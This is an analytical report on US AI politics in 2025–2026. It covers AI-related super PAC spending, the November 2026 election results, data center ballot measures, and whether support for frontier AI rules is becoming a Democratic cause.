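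Congress had already turned this kind of agreement into law. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires websites to remove them. Melania Trump supported it, and its main Senate sponsors were Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Within weeks, Cruz was pushing for a ban on state AI laws, so his support for this narrow protection did not mean he wanted broader rules.

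| Measure | Kind of outcome | Conservatives' likely contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Blocked deregulation | Probably decisive |
| Defence bill, December 2025 | Blocked deregulation | Important, alongside Democrats |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Attempted deregulation, partly stalled | Probably the exception for child safety |
| Take It Down Act and the Texas and Utah laws | Narrow protections in force | Large, though not only from critics of the industry |
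| GUARD Act and Florida's S.B. 482 | Narrow protections proposed | Large |
| Order of June 2026 and the September accord | No binding rules for companies | Little evidence of any |
| FRONTIER Act | Binding frontier rules proposed, with preemption | Republican co-authors, some of them cautious |
| Utah's H.B. 286 | Binding frontier rules defeated | A Republican sponsor against a Republican White House |

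We would expect this pattern from the rules of American lawmaking as much as from conservatives' opinions. A few Republican senators could stop the ban just by joining the Democrats, but to pass a frontier law they would need House and Senate leaders to schedule it, 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign it. The same people can therefore stop a ban and fail to pass a law without having lost any influence.

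The conservative demand for export controls had better prospects in Congress at the end of 2026. Humans First had asked for them in October, and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia in November gave both parties a reason to tighten limits on chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding restrictions to the year-end defence bill. Republican leaders had wanted to use the previous year's bill to block state AI laws. Chip controls would restrict what American companies may sell abroad, but they would not require anyone to test a model before releasing it in the United States.

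## What did the 2026 elections show about cross-party support for AI rules?

The November 2026 elections were a poor test of whether Republicans can safely support AI rules. Most Republicans funded by supporters of stricter rules lost, but so did the Republicans in close races funded by the AI industry. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so Republicans in close races were at a serious disadvantage whatever they thought about AI. Republican primaries are a fairer test. Supporters of stricter rules had some success in them, but their advertisements rarely mentioned AI.

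### One network, two parties

The two largest AI political networks each ran one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules, had Think Big and American Mission. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had the Jobs and Democracy PAC and the Defending Our Values PAC. Still, both networks support some guardrails, including protections for children online, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu.

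American Mission's first advertisement, for Chris Gober in a Texas Republican primary, didn't mention AI. It called him a "Trump conservative" who would help America beat China, as Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Curi reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) that most of the television and digital advertising the two networks paid for in nearly 50 races didn't mention AI either.

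Each network also has a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Public First's nonprofit supplied about $7.9 million of the $8.4 million that its Republican committee had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Gage reports that Anthropic had given that nonprofit $40 million by the election. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money on elections. But this condition has a limited effect, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

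Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to punish politicians for siding with the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance began in June 2026. Axios reported that Democratic organisers founded it. Its donors include AI workers and teachers' unions, and it attacked four Republicans and one Democrat in the general election. Tomorrow Together, led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, a former Kamala Harris campaign official, attacked only Republicans. Unlike the larger networks, both groups wanted to make AI itself an election issue.

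These groups also had different goals for the parties. Public First hoped Democrats and Republicans would both adopt AI rules as their own cause. Gage describes the other two as trying to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI money. If those two groups succeeded, Public First's task would be harder.

### Why the spending totals differ

By 6 November, committees that favoured the industry had reported $27.9 million of independent expenditures to the Federal Election Commission, and committees that favoured stricter rules had reported $44.4 million, according to the Transformer tracker that Gage cites. The networks' own figures are much higher, at more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. The gap for Public First is larger than these totals suggest, because the $44.4 million also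 includes Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and other allies.

An independent expenditure is money a group spends urging people to vote for or against a particular federal candidate, without coordinating with any campaign. It doesn't include salaries, general advertising about AI policy or spending on state races, such as the over $2 million Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Public First gave $3 million to another committee supporting Scott Wiener in California, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. These two payments explain only part of the difference, and neither network has published a full breakdown.

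Trackers' totals also differ. The writer Molly White counts $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is about $7 million more than the two Transformer figures combined, perhaps because White includes different committees.

By any of these counts, AI money was a small part of election spending. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

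### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive AI contest was a Democratic primary, so it couldn't show how Republican voters would respond to a candidate who supported AI rules. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, puts spending on his side at $19 million, presumably because it also counts allied groups.

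Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that Democratic voters disliked AI rules. Bores was far behind the leading candidates when Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, and Weigel reported then that the attack had boosted his campaign.

Politicians could still have learned that writing an AI law might draw $8 million in attack ads. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who later proposed a pause on advanced AI, said many consultants were telling their clients "just don't touch the issue at all", according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. Such warnings could also discourage Republicans, who would have to worry about the White House as well.

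Leading the Future's victory drew protests from OpenAI employees, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would give nothing more. The network claimed to represent both parties, but it had now lost its best evidence of support from Democratic donors.

### Who won in November

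In Bloomberg's early count, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future were winning, with two races undecided, as were 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. This doesn't mean that voters preferred candidates who favoured light rules, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, and many of them had little record on AI. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

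The main candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost. Of these, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whom two linked committees supported with $4.8 million. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana's first district and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's first, both backed by the network, also lost. In Mississippi, Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's close race was still undecided at the time of Bloomberg's count.

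The Democrats backed by Public First did better than the Republicans. The Democrats who won included Wiener, Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Brian Poindexter in Ohio. Four Republicans lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only Republican it backed who won.

Ricketts is a weak example of the strategy's success. Public First spent $263,000 on him in his primary (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*), but he was already a senator from a Republican state, and Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his general election opponent, the independent Dan Osborn.

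### Did their views on AI cost Republicans votes?

The simplest check is to compare Public First's Republicans with Republicans who had other supporters.

| Supporter | What it wanted | Results for Republicans in notable races |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter AI rules | Lost four, won one |
| Leading the Future | Light AI rules | Lost three, with Mississippi undecided in the early count |
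| Alliance for a Better Future | AI development, with Republicans in office | Lost four |
| Senate Leadership Fund | A Republican Senate | Lost its top five races |

The Alliance for a Better Future supported Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan, Ashley Hinson in Iowa and Roger Marshall in Kansas. Its adviser Brad Littlejohn has criticised the AI industry, but Gage classes the group as pro-AI. In its Kansas advertisement, the group promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The group's election spending suggests it is friendlier to the industry than Littlejohn's remarks imply.

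The Senate Leadership Fund is a useful comparison because it exists to elect Republicans and has no particular aim on AI. It spent more than $558 million, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, which reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Some of the fund's candidates may also appear in the other rows. Even so, Republicans backed by every kind of group lost close races, so we can learn little from the defeats of Public First's candidates about how voters saw their position on AI.

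In Florida's 25th district, each of the two AI networks supported the party we might have expected the other to support. Leading the Future, which favors light rules, had spent more than $300,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, during the primaries, and Public First supported Singer, his Republican opponent. Moskowitz won, but this is weak evidence that voters preferred light rules, because he already held the seat and it was a strong year for Democrats.

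A better study, which nobody appears to have published, would compare Public First's candidates with similar Republicans who had no AI money. It would measure how far each candidate's margin fell below Trump's 2024 margin in the same district. Suppose the average drop was 9 points for Public First's candidates and 10 points for the others (both figures are invented). There would then be no sign that Public First's support hurt its candidates, even if all of them had lost. But individual candidates often do several points better or worse than their party, so a study of five people could detect only a large effect.

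Tomorrow Together attacked six candidates and Guardrails Alliance attacked five, and all of them lost. Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, was on both lists, so there were ten targets in total. These results are also hard to interpret, because nine of the ten were Republicans in a bad year for their party.

The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, so a swing towards Democrats can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and another $300,000 supporting his opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The money may have made the difference, but one race isn't enough to separate its influence from local reasons for wanting a new representative.

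Husted's defeat may also discourage other Republicans from changing position. As lieutenant governor, he had welcomed data centers to Ohio. As a senator, he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). AI critics still spent more against him than against any other candidate. Their groups had reasons to distrust a late convert, but a Republican considering the same move might conclude that it wouldn't protect them.

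### What the Republican primaries showed

All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so party loyalty can't decide the result. A Republican primary is a better test than a general election of whether support for AI rules, or money from people who want them, makes a candidate unacceptable to Republican voters.

All five Republicans in the table backed by Public First had won their party's nomination. White reports that the network had spent $960,000 on Marques in his Alabama primary. Defending Our Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that by early June the PAC had also spent $879,000 on Representative Celeste Maloy's primary in Utah and about $302,000 on John Cowan's runoff in Georgia, much of it for mail to voters. Maloy has shown an interest in AI rules by introducing a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

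The count of five nominations out of five comes from a list of November candidates, which leaves out anyone who lost a primary. Political groups also tend to back candidates who are already likely to win. *Election results*, White's running tally, showed on election night that cryptocurrency and AI groups had achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. Leading the Future was active in Republican primaries too. By mid-March, its American Mission committee accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related PAC spending in Texas's congressional races, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

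The primaries are also weak evidence about persuasion, since the networks' advertisements seldom mentioned AI. A voter who chose Marques after receiving mail about other issues wasn't endorsing safety tests. At most, these results suggest that help from an AI safety group doesn't stop a Republican from winning a nomination. A stronger test would be a primary in which two Republicans disagreed about frontier rules and both campaigned on the issue.

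Donalds's election as governor of Florida showed that a prominent Republican could support state AI regulation in 2026 and win a statewide race. He had the support of Leading the Future, whose funders oppose state regulation, and also appeared in advertising for Public First's conservative project. His victory doesn't show that his position gained him votes, or that he would support rules for frontier models in particular.

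### The exit poll and the data center votes

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

The Blaze column *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) argues that AI mattered much less than that. It cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which AI and data centers ranked 19th among issues, and exit polls in which almost 40 percent of voters named the economy as their top concern. These results are compatible because a voter can call ten issues major factors but name only one as the most important. AI therefore mattered somewhat to many voters but probably decided few votes by itself.

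The clearest votes against the industry were local. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, with the only exception in Harwood, North Dakota. About half the measures were in Ohio. Some banned data centers or suspended their construction, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. Residents are most likely to organise a vote where a project has already angered them, so these places were not a random sample of the country.

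Votes against data centers don't show support for rules on frontier AI models. Voters may be worried about noise, water, farmland or their electricity bills, which safety tests for AI models wouldn't address. Blocking a data center also does little to make AI safer if the company builds elsewhere. Someone can reasonably hold either position without the other. The Cato Institute's author, for example, opposes a national ban on data centers but thinks local communities should be free to reject them. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require safety measures for powerful models without restricting data center locations.

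South Carolina provides the strongest evidence that a Republican lost a seat because of data centers. Graham said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers", and Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" for the rest of the campaign. Andrews's win was a surprise, but Graham had been a senator only since July, and Democrats were winning in other conservative states, including Texas. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andrews also promised more protection for children online and phone-free schools. Her victory is better evidence of support for those policies than for safety tests.

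### Has AI regulation become more Democratic?

Democrats campaigned against the technology industry much more than before. According to Ynet, they ran 659 different advertisements mentioning data centers in this election cycle and another 387 attacking large technology companies. They had run none mentioning data centers between 2020 and 2024. Rouhandeh found that groups critical of AI had spent $9 million against Republicans by late October, but less than $1 million against Democrats.

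These advertisements gave viewers a fairly clear cue from political elites that Democrats oppose the AI industry and Republicans serve it. The cue also matched how members of Congress behaved on data centers. In a Newsweek scorecard that runs from 1 for sceptics to 5 for enthusiasts, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. The rest of the scorecard was largely mixed across party lines. If voters come to see data centers as the main AI issue, they could also come to see rules for frontier models as Democratic, even though little in the rules themselves justifies that label.

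Democratic leaders encouraged this association after the vote. Casar said the new House majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts predicted that technology executives would receive so many subpoenas they would have to plant new forests. Neither statement mentioned a particular safety rule. They may affect Republican voters as Al Gore's climate speeches did, by connecting a policy to a politician those voters already disliked.

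The election also changed who supports frontier rules in Congress. Wiener and Rutinel wrote two of the country's most ambitious state AI bills, and Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. Public First had hoped to elect about as many Republicans as Democrats, or at least enough to make the cause look bipartisan, but most of the Republicans it backed in close races lost. Even if no voters changed their views on AI, the best-known supporters of strict rules in the new Congress will be more Democratic than Public First intended.

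However, Republican strategists have begun to blame their party's position on AI for part of the defeat. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it. If Republican candidates agree, they will have a reason to move closer to their voters, most of whom already want more regulation. Brad Carson of Public First expects politicians in both parties to be critical of technology companies by 2028, though he has an interest in saying so.

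Democrats haven't become uniformly hostile to the industry either. Representative Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat who had received more than $1 million from pro-AI groups by late October, according to Rouhandeh, and he kept his seat. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future's Democratic committee supported, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, asked for federal guardrails. Adam Kovacevich, a Democrat who runs a technology industry group, points out that Democratic candidates for governor who did not support data center bans did better than those who did. That comparison is weak, because candidates who support bans may run in different kinds of states, but it gives moderate Democrats an argument against making opposition to AI the party's position.

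The campaign probably strengthened the link between Democrats and opposition to AI companies, at least among politicians. It is less clear whether voters now see safety tests as a Democratic policy, because nobody seems to have asked similar groups of people before and after the campaign which party they associate with a particular test.

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so its bills can't yet show whether the parties will work together on AI rules. The early signs are mixed. Obernolte's possible withdrawal from the FRONTIER Act suggests the parties are moving apart on AI rules, but the new House caucus on AI safety and Ted Cruz's interest in catastrophic risk suggest they could still cooperate.

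Democrats still need Republican votes to pass a law, as Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election. But Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help. Many voters may therefore first see the new Congress's AI policy when Democrats question technology executives on television, long before the two parties can agree on a bill.
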